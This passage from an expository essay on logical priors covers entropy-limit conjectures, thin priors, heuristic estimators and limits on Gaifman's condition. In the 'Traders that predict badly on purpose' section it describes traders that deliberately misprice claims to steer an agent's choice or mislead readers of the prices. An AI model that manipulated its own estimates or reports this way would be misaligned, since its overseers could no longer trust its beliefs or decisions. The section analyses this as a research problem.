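where λ can be any number from 0 up to infinity. After nine black ravens out of ten, λ = 0 gives 90%, λ = 2 gives 83%, and an infinite λ gives 50%. Carnap offered little guidance on how to choose λ, so the formula leaves a whole range of priors.

Moving the statistics into the premises removes λ, but not the problem of universal statements. We can add the premise that "all ravens are black" has probability 0.7. The principle then spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly, and any given raven is black with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85. But someone still has to supply the 0.7, and for a statement like Con(PA), a logical prior was supposed to provide that number.

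### The entropy-limit conjecture

Logicians have two ways to extend maximum entropy to infinitely many names, but don't know whether the two always agree. Both use the *n-entropy* of a distribution, which is its entropy over all the ways of deciding the atomic sentences that use only the first n names.

In the *entropy-limit* approach, due to Owen Barnett and Jeff Paris, we first assume that only n things exist. "Every x is black" becomes "t1 is black and ... and tn is black", and "some x is black" becomes "t1 is black or ... or tn is black". We then find the distribution with the most entropy that satisfies these finite versions of the premises, and let n grow.

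Williamson's *maximal-entropy* approach compares distributions over the whole infinite language from the start. One distribution counts as having more entropy than another if its n-entropy is higher for every n beyond some point. We then use a distribution that satisfies the premises, provided no other distribution that satisfies them has more entropy.

The *entropy-limit conjecture* is that if the first approach yields a limit that satisfies the premises, that limit is the only answer the second approach gives. In *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture*, Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2020) argue that a proof would support the idea that there is one canonical inductive logic, which Carnap sought without success. They prove the conjecture for a premise that begins with "for every" and has no other quantifiers. Earlier work covered premises with only "there is", and languages whose predicates,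 such as "is black", each describe one thing at a time. In a 2023 survey, Williamson lists no counterexample and calls the conjecture one of the central open questions in the field.

Premises that mix the two quantifiers are harder. *The Entropy-Limit (Conjecture) for Σ2-Premisses* (Landes, 2020) studies one of the simplest, "there is an x that stands in the relation U to every y", which can be read as "someone likes everyone". This is a Σ2 sentence, in which "there is" comes before "for every".

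With n people, there are n × n facts about who likes whom, and the finite version of the premise requires at least one person who likes all n. The distribution with the most entropy gives equal probability to every pattern that has such a person. When n is large, few of these patterns have two such people, so each person has about a 1 in n chance of being the one who likes everyone. Among 1,000 people, the chance that one of the first three likes everyone is only about 3 in 1,000. Apart from that small chance, the likes and dislikes among the first three are fair coin tosses. As n grows, the person who likes everyone almost certainly comes after any fixed point in the list, and in the limit all the facts about who likes whom are independent fair coin tosses.

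If everyone's likes are fair coin tosses, each person has probability 0 of liking everyone, because there are infinitely many people. The probability that at least one of the first n people likes everyone is therefore also 0, for every n. By Gaifman's condition, which both approaches assume, the probability that anyone likes everyone is then 0 too. The limit therefore gives probability 0 to a premise we were certain of. Landes calls this absurd and concludes that the entropy limit should count as undefined here. On that reading, this case doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only limits that satisfy the premises.

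The maximal-entropy approach gives no answer for this premise either. Soroush Rafiee Rad proved that every distribution satisfying the premise has less entropy than some other distribution that satisfies it. Roughly, we can always raise the entropy by sharing the role among more people, and no distribution shares it equally among infinitely many. For some Π2 premises, the entropy limit does not exist.

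These failures matter for arithmetic because the axioms of PA mix the two quantifiers. PA also implies that every number has a larger one, which can't be true if only n things exist. No distribution satisfies the finite version of this premise, however large n is, so the entropy-limit approach can't be applied. Landes and colleagues call this the finite model problem.

The maximal-entropy approach avoids finite domains, but it still assumes Gaifman's condition. If the names are the numerals 0, 1, 2, ..., that condition leaves only one coherent distribution over PA, which therefore has the most entropy. Maximizing entropy then gives the right answer about Con(PA), but the axioms and Gaifman's condition already determine that answer.

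## The view that a prior must not hide what it has learned

People who update by Bayes' theorem can always go back to their prior. After a coin lands heads, they can work out from their beliefs before the toss what they would now believe if it had landed tails. A logical inductor can't go back in this way to before a calculation that its traders have finished. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, sees this as a gap in our understanding of how to update on logical facts, and asks for a *thin* logical prior, meaning a computable prior that starts with a fixed set of logical facts and takes in others only when we explicitly condition on them.

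### Traders that compute out of sight

Benson-Tilsen uses the 10^100th binary digit of π to show that universal inductors contain information about arithmetic that doesn't come from the sentences we condition on. They look like thin priors at first because they have no axioms and receive no theorems.

Suppose we condition a universal inductor on an initial part of PA, perhaps a thousand sentences, which is enough to define π and 10^100. We then ask how likely it is that the 10^100th digit of π is 0. On day 10 the answer is about 50% at best, because there has been no time to compute the digit. On day 10^100 the answer is close to 0 or 1, depending on the true digit. We conditioned on the same sentences both times, but in between, traders computed the digit and their bets on it moved the price.

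These bets affect the answer because, by non-dogmatism for infinite lists, conditioning on enough of PA's theorems makes the others likely too, including the theorem about the digit.

Suppose the digit is 0. On day 10^100 we might want to know what the inductor would have believed if the calculation had given 1. Conditioning on "the digit is 1" no longer gives a reasonable answer, because the price of that claim is now close to zero and the traders have adjusted other prices to reflect the true digit. We can't fix this by removing the traders that computed π either, because countless programs compute π by different methods, often as part of some other calculation.

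A prior can be written down in full and still hide what it has learned. Demski's sampling procedure searches longer and longer for contradictions, and so gradually discards theories that contain the wrong digit. Any prior that is coherent relative to PA gives the true digit probability 1 from the start, so a thin prior must leave open some questions that PA settles. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a thin prior's worlds might only have to respect "and", "or" and "not".

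### A bet on a digit of π

Benson-Tilsen wants a thin prior because of a problem in decision theory called *counterfactual mugging*. Suppose a reliable predictor offers an agent a deal about a distant digit of π. If the digit is 1, the predictor asks the agent for $1. If the digit is 0, the predictor gives the agent $2, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been 1.

An agent that can't yet compute the digit gives each case a probability of 50%. To this agent, a policy of paying is worth

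0.5 × 2 - 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 dollars.

Later the agent computes the digit and finds that it is 1. Paying would now lose it a dollar for nothing, so it refuses. The earlier agent could foresee this refusal and would have gained by preventing it. Decision theorists call an agent *reflectively unstable* if it has a reason to change how it will decide later. Benson-Tilsen describes the two stages of the agent as having different goals, because the earlier one cares about what happens if the digit is 0 and the later one does not.

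If the deal depends on a physical coin, the agent can choose a policy using its prior from before the toss, then keep to that policy whatever it observes. Decision theorists call this approach *updateless*. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that the approach needs a prior to go back to, which a logical inductor doesn't have. It adds that universal inductors were an attempt to supply one but don't work for this purpose.

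The post's own example involves a secret. An agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, while a predictor thinks the two are equally likely. The agent can take 5 dollars or 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives a large reward, say 100 dollars, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. Taking the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1 is worth

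0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (10 + 100) = 57.50 dollars

on average, but an agent that relies on a logical inductor learns to take the 10 every time. When the bit is 0 there is no reward to win, and when it is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise. The post argues that such cases are common. Poker players face them, and so does anyone who behaves the same way with or without a secret, so that nobody can tell when there is one.

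Whether an agent should keep to its old policy is less clear when the uncertainty was only about mathematics. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether we should go on caring about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 after calculating that 2 + 2 = 4. It then considers an agent that has to write a more powerful program to face the bet in its place. The agent can't compute the digit, so it does best to write a program that will pay. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* concludes that a powerful program that refuses to pay is "reflectively inconsistent in some sense". This argument shows that the weaker agent would want the program to pay, but not that the program makes a mistake by refusing.

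Benson-Tilsen's proposal avoids the example of 2 + 2 = 5 because a thin prior may have some logical facts built in from the start. An agent that has always known that 2 + 2 = 4 has never had a reason to make deals about the alternative. Only facts that the agent learns later make it unstable.

### What a thin prior would have to do

Benson-Tilsen lists four requirements:

1. *Updateless.* Computing the prior more precisely must not bring in new logical facts. A prior has brought in a fact once it starts to give less weight to worlds in which the fact is false. Benson-Tilsen would accept a prior that is "updateless enough", perhaps judged by whether the resulting agent is stable.
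2. *Knows the consequences of policies.* An agent has to use the prior to choose between policies, so the prior must contain reasonable beliefs about what each policy would lead to.
3. *Can learn from computations.* The world is complicated, and an agent with more time to think should be able to benefit from what it calculates.
4. *Thin, not small.* A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that we compute once and then use to decide which calculations to run next.

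A small prior is easy to obtain. We could run a logical inductor for ten days, freeze its prices, and use them to choose a program that makes all later decisions. The resulting agent would be trivially stable, but we could say only that it does whatever looked best on day 10. Benson-Tilsen would still accept a small prior if it contained enough information for the agent to learn from later calculations and we understood it well.

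The first two requirements are hard to meet together. On day 10, a logical inductor has not learned the distant digits of π, but it has also learned very little about what any policy would lead to. By the time its traders have worked out the consequences of policies, they have also worked out many other facts. A thin prior would have to separate the two kinds of knowledge, but the consequences of a policy are often results of calculations too.

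Benson-Tilsen leaves open what kind of mathematical object would do this. One candidate is a single distribution over infinite strings, which we condition on the results of calculations. A more general candidate is a rule that takes any list of results, true or false, and returns a distribution describing a world in which the calculations came out that way. This rule need not agree with conditioning, so the distribution it returns for "the digit is 1 and the bridge holds" may differ from the one we get by taking its distribution for "the digit is 1" and conditioning on the bridge holding.

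None of the four requirements mentions sentences that no calculation settles. If we had a thin prior, we could trace its probability for Con(PA) back to the initial assumptions and the theorems we had supplied, which we can't do with a logical inductor. But we could trace a probability of 1% as easily as one of 99%, so we would need another criterion to choose between them. Benson-Tilsen suggests an analogue of maximum entropy, a state of belief that includes all the given results of calculations and adds no logical information of its own.

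The post also concedes that there may be no purely mathematical answer. Beliefs about what would happen if a calculation had come out differently may be partly subjective, as probabilities and preferences are. The standard for a good thin prior would then depend partly on human judgement.

### Traders that predict badly on purpose

A commenter under the post agrees that hidden updating is an important problem, but would rather study it as a problem about belief than about decisions. The commenter worries that some traders may trade to influence whoever reads the prices. The list of traders includes programs that predict how people will respond to a price and will trade at a loss to produce a particular response.

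*Two Major Obstacles* describes a case in which a trader can do this without losing anything. An agent can take 5 dollars or 10, and it takes whichever the market predicts will leave it better off. One trader, which starts with most of the money in the market, bets that if the agent takes the 10, it will end up with less than 5. The agent therefore takes the 5. The bet is void because the agent didn't take the 10, so the trader gets its stake back and can make the same bet the next day. We could test such bets by having the agent occasionally choose at random, but the post notes that even a rare bad choice could be disastrous.

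Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors learn, in the long run, to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. The commenter accepts this consistency in the limit but doubts that we should trust logical inductors at any finite time, even after they have had more than enough time to learn every logical fact that we know. The logical induction criterion doesn't remove this doubt, since it allows prices to be bad on any finite number of days. Con(PA) poses a further difficulty because no theorem of PA would ever reveal that a trader had pushed its price the wrong way.

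The commenter also accepts that a correct thin prior may depend on human judgement, but thinks there ought to be a solution if we ask only for a prior that is "not actively bad". This lower standard would exclude a price that a trader had set to mislead us, but not a price of 1% for Con(PA) that came from an innocent but odd choice of starting assumptions.

### Estimates that come with reasons

Hidden updating also makes prices hard to explain. If a claim is priced at 98 cents, we can't easily tell which calculations led to that price. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, is looking for a way to make estimates whose reasons we can inspect. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians estimate quantities they can't calculate.

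The number of twin primes is an example. A random number between 1 and N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we know nothing about how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, we can presume that they are independent and multiply their probabilities. This *presumption of independence* gives an estimate of

N × (1/ln N) × (1/ln N) = N/(ln N)²

pairs of twin primes up to N. Between 10,000 and 10,100, for instance, we should expect about one pair. The estimate grows without limit as N does, so if we also treat the different pairs as independent of each other, the twin prime conjecture gets a probability of 1.

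Anyone who doubts this estimate can look for the step that fails. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. By the same argument, we would expect infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime, until we notice that one of the two numbers is always even. The probability of 1 is therefore provisional, because it accounts for bad luck but not for the discovery of a new connection between the numbers.

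Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes any set of such arguments and returns a best guess, which they call a *heuristic estimator*. They list six properties it should have. For example, it should accept proofs as arguments, and repeating or reordering the arguments should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

More arguments would not always improve the estimate. Suppose that A, B and C are each 1 or -1, and that we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both -1, the true sum is -1, so the proof doubles our error. Someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed even when the reasons are visible, but visible reasons let a critic respond with the arguments that were left out.

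Christiano and colleagues say that logical induction does a different job. A logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone had found the argument above. It would give weight to such arguments only after they had led to good predictions.

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a progress report for 2025, illustrates the difference with a function that takes strings of n bits. Suppose we have a rough argument that its average output is 0, but we try 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Someone who treats the inputs as a sample concludes that the average is about 1. ARC wants an estimator that answers 100/2^n, which is about 0.0001 for strings of 20 bits, because nobody has yet given a reason why the other inputs should behave like these. If the output is always 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimate should rise once the estimator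 receives it. Until then, the estimator does not generalise from instances, just like the observer who treats the colours of ravens as coin tosses. Logical inductors are good at this kind of generalisation.

ARC currently aims for such estimators to be at least as accurate as random sampling in the same computing time. It hopes to use them to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. If a catastrophe required three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, we could multiply those chances to get a probability of 10^-18, while sampling would need about 10^18 trials to find one case.

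In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieve this aim for one kind of simple neural network with random weights. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and approximate, layer by layer, the averages and correlations of the values inside the network, without running any input through it. For networks with a fixed number of layers and n units in each, they prove that sampling takes about n times as long to reach the same accuracy, if the required error is small enough and the functions between layers are polynomials. In experiments with 256 units per layer, their method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the work, says that the method must also handle trained networks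 to be useful in practice, and leaves that to further research.

These results concern computable quantities, not the limiting probabilities of independent sentences. With enough time, we could check an estimate of a network's average output by calculating that average as accurately as we liked, but no calculation in PA could check a probability for Con(PA) this way.

Christiano and colleagues mention a default for universal statements, which is to multiply the probabilities of all the instances. This gives almost every such statement a probability of 0, and they call the default very bad. They also conjecture that every true mathematical sentence has a heuristic argument for its plausibility. If PA is consistent, the conjecture applies to Con(PA), but we would still need an estimator to turn the argument into a probability.

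## Whether a computable reasoner can satisfy Gaifman's condition

If the instances of a universal statement are independent, Gaifman's condition makes the statement's probability the product of their probabilities, which is the default that Christiano and colleagues call very bad. A worse problem is that no program can compute, or even approach in the limit, a coherent distribution over PA that satisfies the condition.

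### From the condition to all of arithmetical truth

Suppose that P is coherent over PA and meets Gaifman's condition for every property that the language can express. To prove that P must then agree with arithmetical truth, Mercier and colleagues start from the simplest sentences and add one quantifier, an "every" or a "some", at a time:

1. If a program can check a sentence, as with "11 and 13 are both prime", PA proves it or refutes it. Coherence then gives it the right probability.
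2. Suppose "for every n, φ(n)" is true, and its instances already have the right probabilities. Each instance has probability 1, so any finite number of them together have probability 1 as well. By Gaifman's condition, so does the universal statement.
3. Suppose "for every n, φ(n)" is false. Then some instance φ(m) is false and has probability 0. The universal statement implies φ(m), so it can't be more probable.
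4. "There is an n such that φ(n)" is the denial of "for every n, not φ(n)", so its probability is 1 minus a probability that we already know to be right.

Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, so repeating these steps covers every sentence. For the twin prime conjecture, two rounds are enough. The first gives the right probability to each sentence "there is a pair of twin primes above n", and the second gives it to the claim that all these sentences hold.

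Now suppose that P is also limit-computable, so that a program produces a guess g(φ, t) on each day t and the guesses converge to P(φ). Since P(φ) is always 0 or 1, φ is true exactly when

there is a day s such that g(φ, t) > 1/2 on every day t after s.

Arithmetic can express this statement because it is about the outputs of a program. A formula of arithmetic would therefore define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

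We can also derive the contradiction directly. Sentences can refer to their own probabilities, so there is a sentence L that is true exactly when the guesses for L do not eventually stay above 1/2. If L is true, P(L) is 1, so the guesses eventually stay above 1/2, which makes L false. If L is false, P(L) is 0, so the guesses eventually stay below 1/2, which makes L true.

A more powerful computer would not help. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that determines whether any program will stop. With one, a computer could calculate any limit-computable distribution to any desired accuracy. We can imagine a stronger oracle that does the same for programs that use a halting oracle, and so on. Everything these machines compute can be defined in arithmetic, so Tarski's theorem applies to all of them.

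### Asking only about Π1 sentences

We could instead require only that every true Π1 sentence have probability 1. Tarski's theorem does not rule this out. For any Π1 sentence, a program can guess 1 until it finds a counterexample and 0 from then on, and these guesses converge to the sentence's truth value.

Garrabrant and colleagues state without proof that no limit-computable distribution can be coherent and also become certain of every true Π1 sentence. The proof below uses programs that can consult a halting oracle.

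We number these programs and run each one with its own number as the input. We call a program a *zero-program* if it outputs 0 and a *one-program* if it outputs 1. Many programs are neither. A *sorter* is a program with a halting oracle that answers "zero" or "one" about every program. It must be right about all the zero-programs and one-programs, but it can give either answer about the others.

No sorter exists, because if one did, we could write a contrary program that runs the sorter on its input and outputs 1 if the sorter returns "zero" and 0 if it returns "one". When we run the contrary program on its own number, the sorter is wrong either way. If the sorter returns "zero", the contrary program outputs 1, so it is a one-program. If the sorter returns "one", the contrary program outputs 0, so it is not a one-program.

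Now suppose that P is coherent over PA, limit-computable, and gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. We can turn P into a sorter.

Let Z(e) be "program e is a zero-program" and O(e) be "program e is a one-program". If Z(e) is true, there is a finite record of the whole run of program e, including the oracle's answers. For each program the oracle said stops, the record can include the run in which it stops. No finite record of a run can show that the other programs the oracle was asked about never stop, but "none of these programs ever stops" is a true Π1 sentence, so P gives it probability 1. PA can check the rest of the record, and therefore proves that this Π1 sentence implies Z(e). So P(Z(e)) is 1. Likewise, P(O(e)) is 1 whenever O(e) is true.

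PA also proves that Z(e) and O(e) are never both true, since a program given the same input and the same correct answers can't produce two different outputs. If e is a one-program, P(O(e)) is 1, so P(Z(e)) must be 0.

The last step is to estimate P(Z(e)) with a halting oracle. We take the guess for day 1 and ask the oracle whether any later guess differs from it by more than 0.1. The oracle can answer because a program could search for such a guess and halt when it found one. If there is one, we move on to day 2, and so on. The guesses converge, so we eventually reach a day whose guess is within 0.1 of all later guesses, and therefore of P(Z(e)). We answer "zero" if that guess is above 1/2 and "one" otherwise. This procedure is a sorter, but no sorter exists, so P doesn't exist either.

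Mercier and colleagues use a similar idea to prove that no coherent distribution over PA is computable. If one were, a program could use it to list a completion of PA, which no program can do. The program would go through the sentences in order, adding each sentence or its negation so that everything added so far had positive probability together. Rising lower bounds that converge to the probabilities can't be computed either, because a lower bound for the negation of φ gives an upper bound for φ, and the two bounds together would make the probability computable.

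### True Π1 sentences with probabilities near zero

A small change to the contrary program yields a stronger result. This result requires only that P be coherent over PA and limit-computable, with no assumption about how P treats Π1 sentences.

The new contrary program takes a number e and considers a thousand sentences: "program e outputs 1 when run on its own number", "program e outputs 2 when run on its own number", and so on up to 1,000. It uses the halting oracle to estimate, to within 0.0001, the probability that P gives each sentence, then outputs the number whose sentence has the lowest estimate.

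At most one of the thousand sentences can be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the lowest is at most 0.1%. When we run the contrary program on its own number, it therefore produces an output that P gave a probability of at most 0.12%. The sentence describing this output is true and, as before, follows from a true Π1 sentence about programs that never stop. This Π1 sentence therefore also has a probability of at most 0.12%.

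With a million possible outputs and finer estimates, the bound falls to about one in a million. Every coherent, limit-computable distribution over PA therefore gives some true Π1 sentences probabilities as close to zero as we like. Demski's prior and the limit of every logical inductor are such distributions.

Bob's 99% for Con(PA) is better than Alice's 1%, but if his probabilities are coherent and limit-computable, there are other true Π1 sentences that he is at least 99.9% sure are false. Adding any one of these sentences to the axioms corrects his probability for it, but by the same argument there is then another. A logical inductor's Occam bounds prevent such errors on very simple sentences, but how simple a sentence must be depends on the inductor's constant C.

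### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

A reasoner that isn't fully coherent might be certain of all the true Π1 sentences. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this possibility at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. According to *New report*, MIRI's 2014 announcement of their work's release, they proved that a reasoner with this certainty and "some plausible coherence properties" must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

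Garrabrant and colleagues state the result as a conflict between four requirements. The probabilities must have a computable approximation, be non-dogmatic, approach 1 for true Π1 sentences, and meet a very weak form of coherence in the limit. The argument about sorters already rules out such a distribution if it is fully coherent, so the theorem matters for reasoners whose limits are not fully coherent.

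A sentence about its own probability shows how certainty about Π1 sentences can spoil a reasoner's beliefs about Π2 sentences. Let λ be the sentence

"for every k and every day s, there is a later day on which the guess for λ is below 1/k."

We can combine k and s into one number, so λ is a Π2 sentence. The only coherence we need is that a sentence has probability 0 if PA proves it contradicts a sentence of probability 1.

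Suppose λ is false. Then for some k and s, the guess for λ is never below 1/k after day s. This is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. It contradicts λ, so λ has probability 0. The guesses for λ therefore tend to 0 and eventually fall below 1/k, which is a contradiction.

So λ is true, and the reasoner's guesses for λ come arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. Since the guesses converge, their limit is 0, and the reasoner becomes certain in the limit that a true sentence is false. The reasoner is also dogmatic, because PA's theorems are true and so PA doesn't refute λ.

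Some reasoners do meet these assumptions. For example, we can give probability 1 to all theorems of PA and all true Π1 sentences, and 0 to everything else. This assignment is limit-computable, and every sentence it gives probability 1 is true, so no two of them contradict each other. But the assignment is far from coherent. If the twin prime conjecture is true and PA can't prove it, the conjecture and its negation both get probability 0.

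A logical inductor avoids this by never becoming certain of some true Π1 sentences. Let λ now refer to the inductor's own prices. PA can't refute λ, because if it did, the price of λ would tend to 0, making λ true. By non-dogmatism, the price therefore converges to something above 0, say 20 cents, so λ is false. For some fixed day N, it is then a true Π1 sentence that the price of λ never falls below 10 cents after day N. This sentence contradicts λ, so its own limiting price is at most 80 cents. If the inductor became certain of it, coherence would push the price of λ to 0 and make the Π1 sentence false.

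### Giving up computability, the condition or coherence

Hutter and colleagues keep coherence and Gaifman's condition but give up computability, so nobody can use their prior to answer a question that PA leaves open. Their version of the condition covers functions as well as numbers. The probability that two functions are equal must equal the greatest lower bound of the probabilities that they agree on finite lists of arguments the language can name.

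A compromise is to restrict which sentences the prior covers. Mercier and colleagues note that PA can define truth for sentences with at most n alternations between "every" and "some", for any fixed n. A prior over those sentences can therefore meet the condition and still be definable in arithmetic. But each added alternation makes the prior harder to compute. For a program to compute it outright, we would have to keep to sentences whose quantifiers have limits, such as "for every n below a million". Mercier and colleagues reject this restriction as draconian.

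Gaifman and Snir avoid the problem in another way. They call a distribution definable if arithmetic can define its values on simple empirical sentences alone, such as "the third toss lands heads and the fourth doesn't", since these values determine the rest. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain no arithmetic except the names of numbers, so there is little point in a language that can express more. The definition doesn't help someone who wants a probability for Con(PA).

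Logical induction keeps coherence and computable approximation but gives up Gaifman's condition, even for Π1 sentences. As a result, every inductor assigns near-zero probability to some true Π1 sentences. I think this is better than giving up coherence to get certainty about Π1 sentences. An inductor can assign a low probability to a true Π1 sentence and still predict its instances well, but updating by Bayes' theorem can never correct a probability of 0 for a true Π2 sentence.

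We could also give up much more of coherence. Mercier and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that may be inconsistent. We might then require only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B. They hope this could lead to a computable prior that learns logic as it goes. Weakening coherence in this way would not automatically make Gaifman's condition satisfiable. The argument about λ uses so little coherence that, to escape it, the prior would have to allow beliefs that openly contradict each other, even in the limit.

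### Changing what a bet pays

In logical induction, a trader who holds a share in Con(PA) never collects on it, because PA never proves the sentence. A different payout rule might lead traders to correct the sentence's price. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) propose such a rule in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. They criticise logical induction for ignoring the structure of quantified sentences, and for tying prices to one formal theory without explaining why we should trust that theory. They would like the reason to be that people who bet on the theory make money.

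Π1 sentences on their own are easy to bet on. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of "Bob is immortal". A share in it can pay a dollar immediately, and the holder returns the dollar if Bob dies. Similarly, a share in Con(PA) could pay a dollar now, which the holder returns if anyone finds a contradiction in PA.

Sentences with more quantifiers are harder, because valuing a share on day t by looking only at numbers up to t can give the wrong answer. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true among the numbers up to any t, since t is the largest of them. This method would therefore value the share at a dollar every day.

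Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that if the sentences include all those with four alternating quantifiers, no computable rule can make the value of a share in each sentence tend to 1 dollar when the sentence is true and to 0 when it is false. The result already holds with two alternating quantifiers. Suppose such a rule exists, and let H be the sentence "for every day s, there is a later day on which a share in H is worth less than 50 cents". If H is true, the value of a share in H tends to 1 dollar, so it eventually stays above 50 cents, which makes H false. If H is false, the value tends to 0, so it eventually stays below 50 cents, which makes H true.

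They therefore settle the bet with a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A *Verifier* tries to show that a sentence is true, and a *Falsifier* tries to show it is false. When the sentence begins with "there is", the Verifier picks a finite set of numbers, and the game continues with the claim that at least one of them works. When it begins with "for every", the Falsifier picks the set, and the game continues with the claim that all of them work. Once no quantifiers remain, a program checks the remaining claim and the winner gets a dollar. A share in a sentence gives its holder the right to play as Verifier, and whoever holds a share in the denial plays as Falsifier.

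In the game for the twin prime conjecture, the Falsifier might pick 10 and 1,000. The Verifier then has to find a pair of twin primes above each, such as 11 and 13 for the first and 1,019 and 1,021 for the second. If the conjecture is true, a program can win every such game by searching. For some true sentences with more quantifiers, the Verifier has a winning strategy, but no program can carry one out.

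Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh set up a market of efficient programs that trade shares and play these games, and show that the price of every sentence converges. They also state a theorem that a sentence's price tends to a dollar whenever some program playing Verifier can beat every program playing Falsifier. If this theorem were right, the prices of Con(PA), all other true Π1 sentences and all true Π2 sentences would tend to a dollar. They accept that the limiting prices could not be ordinary probabilities that meet Gaifman's condition for every sentence.

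But the theorem can't hold for computable prices, because we can let H refer to its own price in this market instead of the value of a share. If H is true, a program can win as its Verifier by searching for a later day on which the price is below 50 cents. The theorem then implies that the price tends to a dollar, which makes H false. If H is false, there is a day after which the price never falls below 50 cents, and a program can win as the Verifier of the denial by naming that day. The theorem then implies that the price of the denial tends to a dollar and the price of H to 0, which makes H true.

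The proof wrongly assumes that a trader with a winning strategy will collect the winnings. The rules let players pass while they work out a move, and set no deadline. Someone who holds the denial of Con(PA) is supposed to name a proof of a contradiction, but can pass forever. The trader who holds Con(PA) then never receives the dollar, and eventually runs out of money to buy more shares. A deadline would be unfair to players who need a long search to find a winning move, and by the argument about H, no other adjustment can make the theorem true while the prices remain computable.

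If a sentence has only "there is" in front of a checkable fact, the holder of a share in it can find a suitable number and collect without waiting for an opponent. PA proves all true sentences of this kind, so logical inductors learn them too. The game gives a natural meaning to a share in a quantified sentence, but it does not force the price of Con(PA) up to a dollar.

### Countable additivity

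Gaifman's condition resembles *countable additivity*, a principle philosophers have long argued about. Countable additivity requires that, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. The ordinary laws of probability require this only for finitely many events. De Finetti rejected the stronger principle because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. The tickets' equal chances would have to add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if each is positive and to zero if each is zero.

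Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that agents with limited computing power can't hold beliefs like those about De Finetti's lottery. A computer that receives a possibly infinite set of tickets has to start producing an estimate after reading only part of the set's description. Suppose it has read that the set contains tickets 1 to m and nothing about the rest. The right probability is 1 if the set contains every ticket and 0 if it contains only those m, so any first estimate is off by at least a half in one of the two cases. Lopez-Wild generalises this into a theorem that, on a wide class of collections of events, every computable probability measure that is finitely additive is also countably additive.

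The theorem depends on which descriptions of events the computer receives. Lopez-Wild uses descriptions that narrow an event down by listing sets the event contains and sets that contain it, and defends them as the standard choice for ordered collections. The result changes if we only ask about sets that are finite or leave out finitely many tickets, and each description begins by stating which kind it is. A program can then compute the lottery's probabilities by answering 0 for the finite sets and 1 for the others. Sentences of arithmetic also have finite descriptions, so the argument doesn't carry over to them directly.

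A computable reasoner doesn't need to satisfy Gaifman's condition, because coherent probabilities over sentences are countably additive anyway. Mercier and colleagues prove that every coherent distribution over PA corresponds to a countably additive distribution over completions. This holds because proofs are finite. If an infinite list of sentences contradicts PA, the proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many of them, so the conjunction of those sentences already has probability 0. Probability therefore can't disappear in the limit the way it does in De Finetti's lottery.

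Gaifman's condition is stronger than countable additivity. For the logical inductor whose limiting probability for Con(PA) is 0.7, countable additivity ensures that a completion contains every instance of Con(PA) with probability 1. But it allows completions that contain both every instance and the denial of Con(PA) to have probability 0.3, which Gaifman's condition forbids.

Lopez-Wild also relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so nothing can be a norm for an agent if no computer could comply with it. This counts against Gaifman's condition as a norm for beliefs about arithmetic, and also against coherence, since no computable distribution over PA is coherent. If we require only that an agent's beliefs approach the norm in the limit, a computer can comply with coherence but not with Gaifman's condition, even for Π1 sentences.

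Jennifer Carr, whose defence of ideal norms Lopez-Wild discusses, would not accept this test. Carr holds that a theory of ideal rationality describes what an agent without limits would believe, whether or not anyone can comply. On that view, Gaifman's condition can still describe the right probabilities for arithmetic. It could also help rank computable reasoners on a single sentence, and would favour Bob over Alice on Con(PA). Ranking them overall is harder, because each is almost certain that some true Π1 sentence is false, and we would have to decide which of those mistakes matter more.

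## Whether an explicit prior stays stable as theorems are learned

No computable distribution over PA is coherent, so a prior that a program can compute must leave some theorems in doubt. The obvious way for a reasoner to learn these theorems is to condition on each one when someone proves it. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that a *troll* who reveals only true theorems, but chooses which ones and in what order, can push such a reasoner's probability for a sentence close to 0, then close to 1, then back again, without end.

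### How true theorems mislead

A reasoner who doesn't know all of PA's theorems also doesn't know everything a sentence x implies. Learning that x implies something doubtful makes x more doubtful. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that we can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may make someone trust the axiom less.

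The troll uses consequences that are theorems the reasoner doesn't recognise as such. If y is a theorem, PA proves "x implies y" for any x, so the revelation is true but has nothing to do with x.

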